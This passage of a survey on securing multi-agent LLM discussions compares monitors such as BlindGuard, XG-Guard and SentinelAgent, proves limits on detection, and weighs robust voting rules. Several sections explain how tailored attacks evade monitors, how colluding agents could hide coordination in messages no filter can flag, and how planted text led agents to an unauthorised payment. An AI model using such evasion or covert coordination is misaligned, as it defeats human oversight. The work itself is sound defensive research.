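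Pan and colleagues compared the three monitors on the same attacks, again with GPT-4o-mini, three hostile agents and a quota of three. The table shows averages over the four layouts, with attack success rates taken after the third round. The estimates of recall and false positives rest on the same assumptions as before.

| Measure (%) | No defence | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
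| Attack success: changed instructions, common-sense questions | 40.2 | 24.3 | 22.5 | 18.8 |
| Attack success: changed instructions, general knowledge | 36.8 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| Attack success: changed instructions, mathematics | 15.4 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Attack success: tools | 41.4 | 15.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Attack success: planted memories, PoisonRAG dataset | 22.3 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Attack success: planted memories, common-sense questions | 25.1 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
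| AUC | – | 78 | 95 | 99 |
| Estimated recall | – | 73 | 94 | 98 |
| Estimated false-positive rate | – | 16 | 3 | 1 |

XG-Guard nearly matches G-Safeguard without using labelled attacks. It does much better than BlindGuard against attacks through tools and planted memories, but only slightly better against changed instructions. In the random network, both monitors ended with a 25% attack success rate on common-sense questions, although XG-Guard's AUC was 91% and BlindGuard's was 75%.

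One reason is that agents make some mistakes even without hostile influence, and catching attackers doesn't prevent those. G-Safeguard caught almost every attacker, yet about 19% of the agents still answered the common-sense questions wrongly. If that is roughly the error rate without any attackers, BlindGuard prevented about three quarters of the damage and XG-Guard about four fifths.

### SentinelAgent: suspicious routes

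Some attacks consist of steps that look harmless individually. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for agents that divide up a task and use tools, where a harmful instruction may pass through several agents before it has any effect. The monitor treats the agents and tools as one network and checks it on three levels.

SentinelAgent first checks each agent and tool for behaviour outside its role, and then each message or tool call for manipulation. Ready-made safety models run many of these checks. Finally, SentinelAgent compares the whole route with a library of known attack paths. A language model drafts this library from the system's design, and security experts correct it. If a route matches, SentinelAgent repeats the first two checks to a stricter standard. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person.

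He and colleagues tried SentinelAgent on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose system of cooperating agents. The attacks on the email assistant aimed to make it send unauthorised replies or reveal private information. The attack on Magentic-One made it run harmful code. SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems, but two case studies can't establish what share of attacks it would catch, and they report no false-positive rate or accuracy after repair. He and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor.

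The method may also work less well for discussions. In the email assistant, the attacks used routes that legitimate emails can also take, so SentinelAgent had to rely on the content of the messages and tool calls. In a fully connected discussion, every agent writes to every other agent in each round whether or not there is an attack, so the route gives almost no information about who is hostile.

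### A language model that names a suspect

The simplest monitor to set up is a language model that reads the transcript and names the hostile agent. It needs no training data and can follow the argument, whereas BlindGuard and XG-Guard measure only how much a reply differs from the others.

A monitor of this kind caught Ju and colleagues' own attacker in only 13% of discussions, although they had not retrained the attacker to evade any defence. Across five attacks from earlier work, the monitor named the right agent in 27–60% of discussions. Picking one of the four agents at random would succeed 25% of the time.

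The monitor's detection rate for an attack was a poor guide to how dangerous the attack was. The monitor named the attacker in 59–60% of discussions for two of the earlier attacks, but the honest agents' accuracy was 60% under one and 43% under the other.

This monitor reads only finished discussions, so it can't stop an honest agent from changing its answer. A developer could repeat the discussion without the agent the monitor named, but Ju and colleagues did not test whether that restores the right answer. In 68.5% of discussions with their own attacker, the honest majority chose the attacker's answer and the monitor failed to identify the attacker, so repeating the discussion without the named agent could not have removed the attacker.

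### Beyond the original tests

BlindGuard, XG-Guard and G-Safeguard achieved their strong results on closely related tests, which share many questions, kinds of attack and layouts. A monitor can do well in these tests and fail on other data. *SAIGuard* (2026), which presents a newer monitor, still uses all three as comparisons.

*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested BlindGuard on five datasets. Its AUC ranged from 28% to 79% and averaged 54%, which is close to guessing. At 28%, the monitor usually scored harmless agents higher than harmful ones. Some of the datasets contain unsafe behaviour that arose without an attacker, so the result isn't a direct test of hostile agents in a discussion. It does show that looking for replies that differ from the group works only when the harmful agent's replies are the ones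 that differ.

*CatchBench* notes that the tests of G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and SentinelAgent also concentrate on attacks rather than on agents that fail without an attacker, for example because they rely on outdated information. We therefore can't assume that these monitors will catch faulty agents.

The attackers in the main tests of these monitors took no account of the monitor. Miao and colleagues also tried one simple attack designed around BlindGuard's method, and AUC stayed at 76–84%, about the same as for the ordinary version. However, *Is Monitoring Enough?* (2026) found that while existing attacks were ineffective in monitored discussions, a more determined attack tailored to the monitoring still often succeeded.

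## Why monitoring alone leaves risk

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 discussions, and 10 of them contain a hostile agent. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, both counted per discussion. It catches 9 of those 10 and misses 1. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 990, which is about 50, so only about 15% of its alarms are genuine.

Most of the alarms are false because attacks are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 discussions had a hostile agent, the same monitor would catch 90 of them and raise 45 false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. With only 10 attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be genuine.

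### Errors add up over a discussion

Many monitors judge each message separately, so they have many chances to make a mistake in a single discussion. Five agents who each write one message in each of three rounds produce 15 messages. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest messages, the chance that it flags at least one of 15 is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. The monitor would disturb about 260 of the 990 clean discussions. To disturb fewer than 5% of them, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.34% of honest messages.

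This calculation treats the mistakes as independent, but a monitor that wrongly flags an agent for its unusual style will probably flag that agent again in the next round. The mistakes would then affect fewer discussions but silence the same honest agents repeatedly.

A monitor's misses also add up over several messages. If it catches 90% of hostile messages and blocks only those, an attacker who sends three has a 27% chance of getting at least one through. Isolating the sender after the first flag reduces this to 10%, because the attacker then succeeds only if the monitor misses the first message. But it also excludes an honest agent for the rest of the discussion after a single false alarm.

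The harm from an attack that monitoring misses depends on what the group can do. With one hostile agent among five GPT-4o agents, Liu and colleagues found that the group wrongly answered 8–15% of the questions it otherwise got right. Mistakes are more serious when agents can act. In one of their tests, the task was only to update an address, but a planted text led the agents to an unauthorised request for payment. A single agent only updated the address. In a group of five, two agents recommended paying, the other three then agreed during the discussion, and the system sent the money.

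### The overlap between honest and hostile messages

A better monitor can have both a higher recall and a lower false-positive rate, but the gap between the two has a limit. The limit depends on how much hostile messages differ from honest ones, which statisticians measure by the total variation distance. For any set of possible messages, we can compare the share of hostile messages that fall in it with the share of honest messages that do. The distance is the largest difference between these shares for any set. It is 0% if hostile and honest agents write the same things equally often, and 100% if they never write the same thing.

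The messages that a monitor flags are one such set. Its recall is the share of hostile messages in the set, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest ones. It follows that:

```
recall − false-positive rate ≤ distance
```

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives this bound for detectors of AI-written text, but the bound applies to any two sources of messages. The table below shows it for an invented example with three kinds of message.

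| Kind of message | Honest agents | Crude attacker | Careful attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| Plausible but mistaken argument | 15% | 60% | 55% |
| Pressure or invented evidence | 5% | 30% | 5% |

A monitor that flags everything in the last two rows catches 90% of the crude attacker's messages and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones. No other choice gives a larger gap between these two rates, so the distance is 70%. The same monitor catches 60% of the careful attacker's messages, and the distance is 40%.

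A false-positive rate of 20% per message would be far too high in practice. If the monitor flags only messages in the last row, it wrongly flags 5% of honest messages and catches only 5% of the careful attacker's, which is no better than chance. If it instead flags a random third of the mistaken arguments, recall rises to 18% at the same false-positive rate. The best achievable recall can therefore be well below the 45% that the bound allows.

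The monitor in the opening example has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it needs a distance of at least 85%. For XG-Guard, the earlier estimates of 94% recall and a 3% false-positive rate imply a distance of at least 91% in its tests, so the attackers in those tests must have written very differently from the honest agents.

Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other without removing the overlap, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains. A crude way of scoring messages can lose part of a real difference, but even a clever one can't create a difference where none exists.

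*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used the bound to argue that AI-written text would become harder to detect as language models improved, and found that the estimated distance from human writing was smaller for more advanced models. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that a detector can do much better with several texts from the same source, because the distance between collections of human and AI texts approaches 100% as the collections grow.

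More messages would also help a monitor, but a single discussion may not contain enough. The number needed grows with one over the square of the distance, so a distance of 10% requires on the order of 100 independent messages, while an agent may write only three in a discussion. A monitor could follow the same agent through many discussions, but the agent's messages would not be independent if it behaved honestly until an important question came up.

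### Honest mistakes and planted ones

A wrong derivation can read the same whether its author made a mistake or lied. If an agent working out the minutes in a week writes that 168 × 60 is 10,800, a monitor that sees only the message can't tell whether the error was deliberate.

The monitor could redo the multiplication and block the message. It would then be detecting errors instead of hostility, which is useful, but the monitor has to be able to answer the question. If the question is a difficult medical or legal one, the group may be discussing it because nobody has a reliable answer.

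The overlap also limits the attacker. The other agents see only its messages, so if it wrote exactly what an honest agent would have written in its place, the group would fail no more often than usual. More generally, the attacker can't raise the group's failure rate by more than the distance between discussions with the attacker and discussions with an honest agent in its place. An attacker that does a lot of damage must therefore leave a large difference in the transcripts, but a monitor may need to know the right answer to detect that difference.

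Experiments by Ju and colleagues give an idea of the size of this problem. Their attacker reduced the share of debates in which the honest majority was right from 69.1% to 25.6%. A monitor that had the answer key and flagged every debate that ended with a wrong answer would flag 74% of the attacked debates and 31% of the debates without an attack, a difference of 43 percentage points.

The actual monitor had no answer key, and the two figures given for it earlier count different events. The 13.0% for attacked debates counts only accusations against the trained hostile agent, while the 20.5% for debates without an attack counts any accusation. Because accusations against innocent agents in attacked debates are left out, the figures don't show that the monitor raised more alarms when there was no attack.

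The monitor was also fairly weak. It ran on the same nine-billion-parameter model as the honest agents and had to give its verdict as a single digit, without first writing out any reasoning. That model had failed to detect the manipulation as a participant, so it was unlikely to detect it as a monitor. A stronger model, or the same model with time to check the arguments, might do better.

### When the monitor is weaker than the agents

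A monitor that reads every message needs to be fast and cheap, which gives developers a practical reason to use a weak one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this weakness can be a fundamental disadvantage. Its main theorem concerns a filter that reads messages before they reach a language model and must reject those that would make the model produce harmful output.

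The theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internals. It also assumes that innocent messages are too varied for the filter to accept only a short list of them. The proof relies on a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. The puzzle is quick to make but slow to open, even with many computers working in parallel.

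The best-known time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times, and after each step keeps only the remainder on division by a large number n. The result is:

```
r^(2^t) mod n,   where n = p × q for two secret primes p and q
```

Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else must do the t squarings one after another. If t is chosen well, a large model has time to finish the squarings but a fast filter doesn't.

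Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues show that for any source of varied innocent messages, there is some model and some source of harmful messages that the model acts on but no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

The theorem proves only that some such model exists, so it does not show that every monitor fails. The model built in the proof solves puzzles and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had previously seemed to be of only theoretical interest.

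Even so, the theorem doesn't apply well to a discussion. Honest agents don't search other agents' messages for hidden instructions, so a hostile agent has to persuade them with arguments they can understand. A monitor as capable as the agents can understand those arguments too, and the theorem doesn't cover a monitor that capable.

Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a filter that capable could use it in place of the untrusted model. This objection is weaker for a discussion, where several copies of a model are already running. In a group of five, adding another copy as a monitor might raise the cost by about a fifth.

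The results apply more directly to hostile agents that work together. In another theorem, the sender and the receiving model share a secret key. Under a weaker cryptographic assumption, no filter with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish their messages from innocent ones, even if it is more powerful than the model. Two hostile agents could therefore, in principle, coordinate in messages that look harmless to any monitor, though they would still have to persuade the honest agents openly.

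A further theorem covers filters that read a model's output, which is closer to what a monitor in a discussion does. Such a filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. But the proof constructs the standard of harm along with the model, so that whether an output is harmful cannot be computed in a reasonable time. Wrong answers are rarely that hard to detect. A more common problem is that judging a long argument can take as much skill as answering the question.

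### Claims that only outside evidence can settle

Even a stronger monitor can't check a claim without the relevant facts. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes this point about prompt injection, in which an attacker redirects an agent by planting text in material it reads. The paper discusses an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on that statement if it is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false.

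They argue informally from such cases that no fixed policy can block all deceptive context without also blocking some legitimate messages. A policy that trusts claims of approval lets false ones through, and one that rejects them stops work that someone did approve. An attacker can also manipulate the agent's judgement of what is appropriate rather than its view of the facts, for example by saying that an important client is about to leave, which may be a good reason to act quickly if it is true.

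Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian illustrated the argument with 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which claimed authority for a request in one email and was neutral in the other. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a Meta detector, separated them with AUCs of 43% and 59%, where guessing gives 50%. This isn't surprising, because the emails contained none of the typical phrases that such detectors look for, and nothing in them showed whether the user had given permission. The test therefore supports the argument about missing evidence more than it measures the quality of the detectors.

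The same problem arises in a discussion when an agent reports that it looked something up. An agent or monitor that reads only the messages cannot distinguish a true report from a false one, but a monitor with access to the tool records could compare the report with the actual result.

### Unfamiliar data

The limits described so far apply even to an ideal monitor. Real monitors also lose accuracy on data that differ from their training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures this loss for detectors of malicious prompts, which classify a text by the numbers that a language model computes internally while reading it. The detectors were tested on several kinds of prompt attack, but not on discussions among agents.

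Fomin combined 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 texts. In the usual kind of test, the detector trains on part of every dataset and classifies the rest. A detector built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 99.6% in this test. When Fomin instead held back one entire dataset at a time, so that the detector had seen nothing from that source, its AUC fell to 91.2%. Across four underlying models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

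Despite an AUC of 91%, results differed widely between detectors and datasets. On one dataset of attacks planted in tool results, the detector based on Llama caught 98.9% and the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The Llama detector also wrongly flagged 0.4% of texts in an unfamiliar set of everyday instructions, but 17.4% in an unfamiliar set of company emails. At that rate per message, a monitor would raise at least one false alarm in 94% of clean discussions with 15 messages.

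One possible reason is that most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well by recognising a text's source. Another classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. However, removing 14 features that seemed to act as such shortcuts hardly changed the result, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the loss. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

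When a detector is a language model with instructions, its accuracy can also depend heavily on how those instructions are worded. Fomin gave one model four differently worded sets of instructions for judging the same texts. Its recall on planted attacks ranged from 11%, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. A low recall such as the 13.0% in Ju and colleagues' test may therefore partly reflect the wording of the monitor's instructions.

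A monitor's accuracy can also depend on language. Rassul and Rashid (2026) found in *AgentShield* that two ready-made text detectors flagged nearly everything in Kurdish and Arabic, whether or not it contained an attack. Monitors built for groups of agents are also unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, as BlindGuard's poor results outside its original tests showed.

None of these datasets came from an attacker who was trying to evade the detector being tested. Fomin stresses that a detector can perform well on unfamiliar data and still fail against such an attacker.

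### What monitoring achieves

*Is Monitoring Enough?* provides the best evidence for monitoring, although it also questions whether monitoring is sufficient. It tested two existing attacks on groups of GPT-4o agents. Without a monitor, the attacks lowered the groups' accuracy by 34–53 percentage points. The study then added either G-Safeguard or one of two detectors that developers already use in other applications, SelfCheckGPT and RAGAs. Each monitor caught at least 93.5% of the hostile messages and cut the loss of accuracy to about two points or less.

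Monitoring also constrained attackers who tried to avoid it. When the researchers made the two attacks harder to detect, the monitors caught no more than 8.4% of the messages, but the messages were also much less persuasive, and the groups lost at most 7.6 points. However, the groups still lost 23–45 points to an attack tailored to the monitored setting.

The benefit of a monitor therefore depends on how common tailored attacks are. On the harder of the two question sets, the more damaging of the two existing attacks caused a loss of 53 points without a monitor. With a monitor, the ordinary version caused a loss of at most 2 points and the tailored version at most 45. If one attacker in ten used the tailored version, the average loss would be about 6 points, and monitoring would prevent most of the damage. If half of them did, the average loss would be about 24 points, and monitoring would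 prevent more than half of the damage.

The study's main results don't show how often the monitors flagged honest messages. The small losses under the ordinary attacks suggest that these false alarms did little harm to the answers, but they could still have been frequent enough to burden a human reviewer.

A monitor that stores its scores and the messages also leaves a record, which is useful even if the monitor failed to raise an alarm. After a wrong decision, an investigator can see which argument persuaded the other agents, rerun the discussion without the agent that made it, and check that agent's contributions to earlier decisions. The stored messages can also help train the next monitor, although G-Safeguard's results on unfamiliar attacks suggest that this helps mainly against attacks similar to those already recorded.

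### Decoys

Some monitors avoid the problem of overlap between honest and hostile messages by watching for actions that no honest agent would take. Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield does this for single agents that use tools. It adds fake tools to the agent's list, named for things no legitimate task would require, and plants fake passwords and keys in its environment. It also checks the values the agent passes to real tools against a list of approved ones, such as known bank accounts. An agent that calls a fake tool, sends a fake password or uses an unapproved value sets off an alarm.

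Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield against attacks designed with varying knowledge of the defence. They did 1,728 runs on four models, including 858 on two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. No attack on the commercial models succeeded without setting off an alarm. On the two open models, 7 of the 41 successful attacks evaded detection. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs with GPT-4o-mini.

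The tests on commercial models had many runs but few successful attacks, which makes the result less decisive. GPT-5-mini refused every attack, so there was nothing to detect. On GPT-4o-mini, 43 attacks succeeded and AgentShield caught all of them, but with so few cases the true evasion rate could be as high as about 7%. The approved list also set off more alarms than the decoys did. In the standard test on GPT-4o-mini, it set off 120, and the fake tools set off 15.

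A discussion made only of words has no exact equivalent of a fake tool, which works because an honest agent has no reason to use it. A hostile agent in a discussion does harm by arguing for a wrong answer, and honest agents sometimes do that too.

The closest equivalent to a decoy may be a test question, mixed in with the real ones, whose answer the operator already knows. If honest agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time, an agent that argues for a wrong answer on several of them soon stands out. But a hostile agent can answer honestly whenever a question looks like a test, and easy questions are the most likely to look like one. Honest agents make more mistakes on harder questions, so using those brings back the false alarms.

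A more promising counterpart to the approved list would be a monitor that compares each quotation with its source document and each reported result with the tool records. This would catch invented evidence without having to judge the sender's intentions, but it wouldn't help with arguments that rely only on reasoning. AgentShield's tests included no discussions, so how well either idea would work there is unknown.

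### "Alone" and "eliminate"

*Is Monitoring Enough?* concludes that "monitoring alone does not eliminate adversarial risks". One successful attack is enough to establish this, because the claim is only that some risk remains. No other defence is likely to eliminate these risks either.

A large risk remained even with a monitor in place, at least for the groups in the study. The tailored attack caused a drop in accuracy 68–88% as large as the corresponding existing attack did with no monitor. The comparison is imperfect, because the tailored attack might have done even more damage without a monitor. The remaining risk may be smaller for newer models, since all these groups ran on GPT-4o, which did much worse than its successors in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

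*Is Monitoring Enough?* tested each monitor on its own, so its results don't show how much risk would remain if the group also had another kind of defence. The monitors also had to work from the messages the agents exchanged. The study doesn't show what a monitor could do with tool records or with enough computing time to work through each question itself.

Adding more monitors of the same kind would probably not help much. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but monitors that read the same text tend to miss the same attacks. False alarms also add up. Two independent monitors with false-positive rates of 5% would together flag almost 10% of clean discussions. Against the tailored attack, no monitor in the study caught more than 8.3% of the hostile messages. Even if no two of the three monitors had caught the same message,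 together they would have caught no more than about 22%.

A different kind of defence has a better chance of covering what a monitor misses. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a control in one part of a system can't detect an attack confined to another, and that harm can result from a combination of actions that are each permitted. A hostile agent's message and vote are both permitted, so a monitor can't act until it detects something wrong with them. A voting rule that limits how much any one agent can change the result works even when nobody has identified the attacker.

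## Voting rules that tolerate hostile members

An aggregation rule can limit the damage from a hostile agent without anyone having to identify that agent, because it caps the effect of any single contribution. If a group averages its members' estimates, one absurdly high number can shift the average by any amount. Taking the middle estimate prevents this, because that number then counts only as one more estimate on the high side. Such rules add almost no computation to a discussion, but they depend on enough honest agents holding good answers when the group counts them.

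### Majority vote

Suppose seven agents choose between two options. Each honest agent is right with probability 0.8, the honest agents' errors are independent, and every hostile agent votes for the wrong option. The group needs four right votes, and all of them must come from honest agents. With two hostile agents, at least four of the five honest ones must be right:

```
P(group right) = 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.737
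```

| Hostile agents | Honest agents who must be right | Probability that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 0.967 |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 0.410 |

A single honest agent is right 80% of the time. The group does better than that with one hostile member, but worse with two. But a user who doesn't know which agents are honest can't choose to consult an honest one, and picking one of the seven at random would give the right answer only 57% of the time when two are hostile.

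A majority vote can therefore tolerate any hostile minority only if the honest agents all agree. Otherwise, the right answer's lead among the honest votes must be larger than the number of hostile votes. The calculation also assumes that agents err independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistake, which is a reason to mix models. Finally, it assumes that all votes count equally. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, seven honest agents outvote three hostile ones, but could lose if the votes were weighted by past record.

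The person running the group sees only the total vote count, not the count of honest votes. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) prove that if the winning answer leads by more than F votes, where F is the assumed maximum number of Byzantine agents in the whole group, it also has the most honest votes, because removing up to F hostile votes can't erase the lead. In a group of seven with F = 2, a result of 5–2 passes this test and 4–3 does not.

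### Median and trimmed mean

When the answers are numbers, the counterpart of a majority vote is the median, the middle value in sorted order. Suppose five honest agents estimate a quantity at 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, and two hostile agents both answer 500. The mean rises from 100 to about 214, but the median rises only from 100 to 101.

If fewer than half of the agents are hostile, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest answers. This guarantee is weak if the range is wide. With honest estimates of 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180, the same two hostile answers move the median from 100 to 140. Hostile answers also don't need to be extreme, since in the first example two answers of 102 would have had the same effect as two answers of 500.

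A trimmed mean discards the k highest and k lowest answers and averages the rest. It can tolerate up to k hostile agents, and k must be less than half the number of agents. With k = 2, the first example leaves 100, 101 and 102, whose mean is 101. With k = 3, only the median remains. A larger k protects against more hostile agents but discards more honest answers, which matters when averaging those answers would cancel out their errors.

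### The most central text

Text has no middle value, but a program can choose the answer closest to all the others. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for choosing among several candidate answers. An encoder turns each answer i into a vector u_i, and the rule picks the answer j with the smallest total:

```
total for answer j = Σ p_i × ‖u_i − u_j‖²   (summed over all answers i)
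```

Here p_i is the weight of answer i, which is the same for every answer in an equal vote. Squaring the distances gives remote answers a lot of influence. Suppose five honest answers are identical, and two hostile answers lie 3 and 10 units away from them in the same direction. With every weight set to 1, each honest answer has a total of 9 + 100 = 109, but the nearer hostile answer wins with the lowest total, 5 × 9 + 49 = 94.

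Using plain distances is safer. In the same example, each honest answer's total is then 3 + 10 = 13, while the nearer hostile answer's is 5 × 3 + 7 = 22. If the honest answers are identical, this version tolerates just under half of the group being hostile, as a majority vote does.

The rule tolerates far fewer hostile agents if the honest answers differ. Suppose five honest answers are each at a distance of 1 from every other answer, and two hostile agents give identical text. Each honest answer has a total distance of 4 + 2 = 6 from the others, while the hostile text has a total of 5 and wins because it is the lowest. Adding more honest agents doesn't help if their answers are just as varied.

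One alternative is to find the largest group of similar answers and choose the most central answer within it. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) compared this rule with choosing the most central answer overall, using each to select answers for training language models. The largest-group rule led to a score of 51.10, against 48.17 for the other rule. The largest-group rule would still fail in the example above, where the hostile pair is the largest group.

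Another option is to have separate agents score the answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) combines their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. This works as long as most of the scoring agents are honest, so it requires an honest majority among them instead of among the agents that answer.

### The 3F+1 bound

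These rules assume that everyone counts the same votes. A trusted coordinating program can ensure this, but without one, each agent must count for itself, and a hostile agent can send different votes to different members. The classical result on Byzantine agreement is that, without digital signatures, a group with F hostile members needs at least 3F+1 members in total to guarantee that the honest ones can agree.

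A group of three agents is too small to withstand one hostile member. Suppose agent 1 sends its answer to agents 2 and 3, which then tell each other what they received. Agent 2 received "A", but agent 3 reports having received "B". Either agent 1 sent different answers or agent 3 is lying, and agent 2 can't tell which. Agent 2 must therefore accept A in case agent 1 is honest. By the same reasoning, agent 3 must accept B if that is what it received. So if agent 1 is hostile and sent them different answers, the two honest agents end up disagreeing.

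A fourth agent solves the problem by adding another report. Each of the three receivers can then take the majority of its three reports, so one liar can no longer divide the honest agents.

Unforgeable signatures also help because they prevent agent 3 from misreporting what agent 1 sent. They remove the 3F+1 requirement only if messages arrive within a known time. Xu and Ounis use signatures but keep the requirement because their system allows for unpredictable delays.

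Under this bound, seven agents can withstand two hostile members, and ten can withstand three. Anand and Pappas (2026) also state in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that if some agents have no direct link to each other, the network must stay connected after the loss of any 2F agents. Exact agreement also takes at least F+1 rounds of messages.

The standard discussion avoids most of this difficulty because the coordinating program gives every member the same replies. The bound matters more for groups whose members come from different companies and may have no coordinator they all trust.

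### Agreement and correctness

Byzantine agreement ensures that the honest agents end with the same answer, and that if they all began with the same answer, they keep it. It doesn't ensure that the answer is right, so if every honest agent begins with the same mistake, they will all keep it even when the procedure works perfectly.

Xu and Ounis's agents judged 50 claims about the climate. On 14 of them, the most common honest verdict differed from the dataset's reference label, partly because some labels went beyond the evidence the agents could see. A voting rule that protected the honest verdict perfectly would therefore still have produced an answer that counted as wrong on 28% of the claims.

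Language-model agents may fail to agree even when none of them is hostile. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Any agent's starting number was a valid answer, so no agent had a reason to hold out. Only 41.6% of 600 games without a hostile agent ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell as groups grew. Warning the Qwen3-14B agents that hostile members might be present lowered their rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When hostile agents took part, the groups usually ran out of time instead of settling on a bad number.

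Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a small Llama model. The bound allows for up to seven hostile agents in addition to these 15, but it guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, not that agents will follow one on their own. In one set of ten games with four hostile agents, the honest agents agreed three times. When a program removed the four highest and four lowest numbers before each agent revised its own, they agreed all ten times. Trimming also worked in every game when the program assumed six hostile agents but there were only four, two or none. These hostile agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where trimming removes their numbers. Anand and Pappas caution that a hostile agent could evade trimming by keeping its numbers within the honest agents' range.

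In another game of this type, Ju and colleagues found that three honest agents met at one position in 46% of games without an attacker and in 14% of games with their trained attacker.

All these agents ran on fairly small models, and stronger ones may do better. A discussion that ends in a vote also doesn't need unanimity, but a majority can be temporary. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of three agents who answer 17, 17 and 13. The answer 17 may be wrong, and the majority for it may disappear in the next round, so the result can depend on when the group counts the votes.

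### When the count comes too late

In their debate experiment, Ju and colleagues counted only the honest agents' votes, yet the majority's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 25.6% under their own attack and to 46.3% under the strongest attack from earlier work. The attacks had corrupted the honest votes themselves, so no voting rule that accepted those votes as cast could have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

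In the seven-agent example, a group with one hostile agent that persuades nobody is right with probability 0.901. If that agent also lowers the honest agents' accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6, the probability drops to 0.544, even if their errors remain independent. This is much lower than the probability with two hostile agents that only vote.

### Voting on first answers

The group can avoid this damage by counting the answers from the Propose phase, before the attacker has said anything. The attacker can then influence the result only through its own vote, but the group loses any accuracy the discussion would have added.

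Du and colleagues' early results suggested that about half of the improvement came from discussion. Later comparisons mostly found a smaller share. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the first answers was right 76.9% of the time on average, while the best form of discussion reached 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The gap for Qwen came largely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the same form of discussion 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and discussion 73.4%.

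Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In their model, an agent keeps a tally for each possible answer, adds one for every reply it reads, and chooses answers in proportion to their tallies. Suppose the tallies are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, and the agent reads five replies that are each right with probability 0.6. On average, it adds 3 to the right answer's tally and 2 to the wrong one's, so its belief in the right answer stays at 60%. Discussion changes individual beliefs but doesn't improve them on average.

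A hostile agent upsets this balance. If it writes one of the five replies and always supports the wrong answer, the replies add an average of 2.4 to the right answer and 2.6 to the wrong one, and belief in the right answer falls to 54%. The model doesn't account for the quality of arguments, so it can't explain cases in which a good argument corrects the group.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that discussion among copies of one model overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities. But a plain vote did just as well as discussion when given the same number of generated answers. Across 23 small models, a single agent was right 80.4% of the time, discussion 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange.

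Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found a small advantage for discussion over a plain vote. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and similar computing budgets, discussion scored 70.0% and voting 68.7%. With only 1,000 questions in the test, that gap could be due to chance.

Even a real gain of that size would justify discussion only if attacks were rare. The attacker in Ju and colleagues' study lowered the honest majority's accuracy by 43.5 points. If discussion added 1.3 points without an attacker, it would do more harm than good once such an attacker joined about 3% of discussions. If it added 4 points, the break-even rate would be about 9%. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different models and questions.

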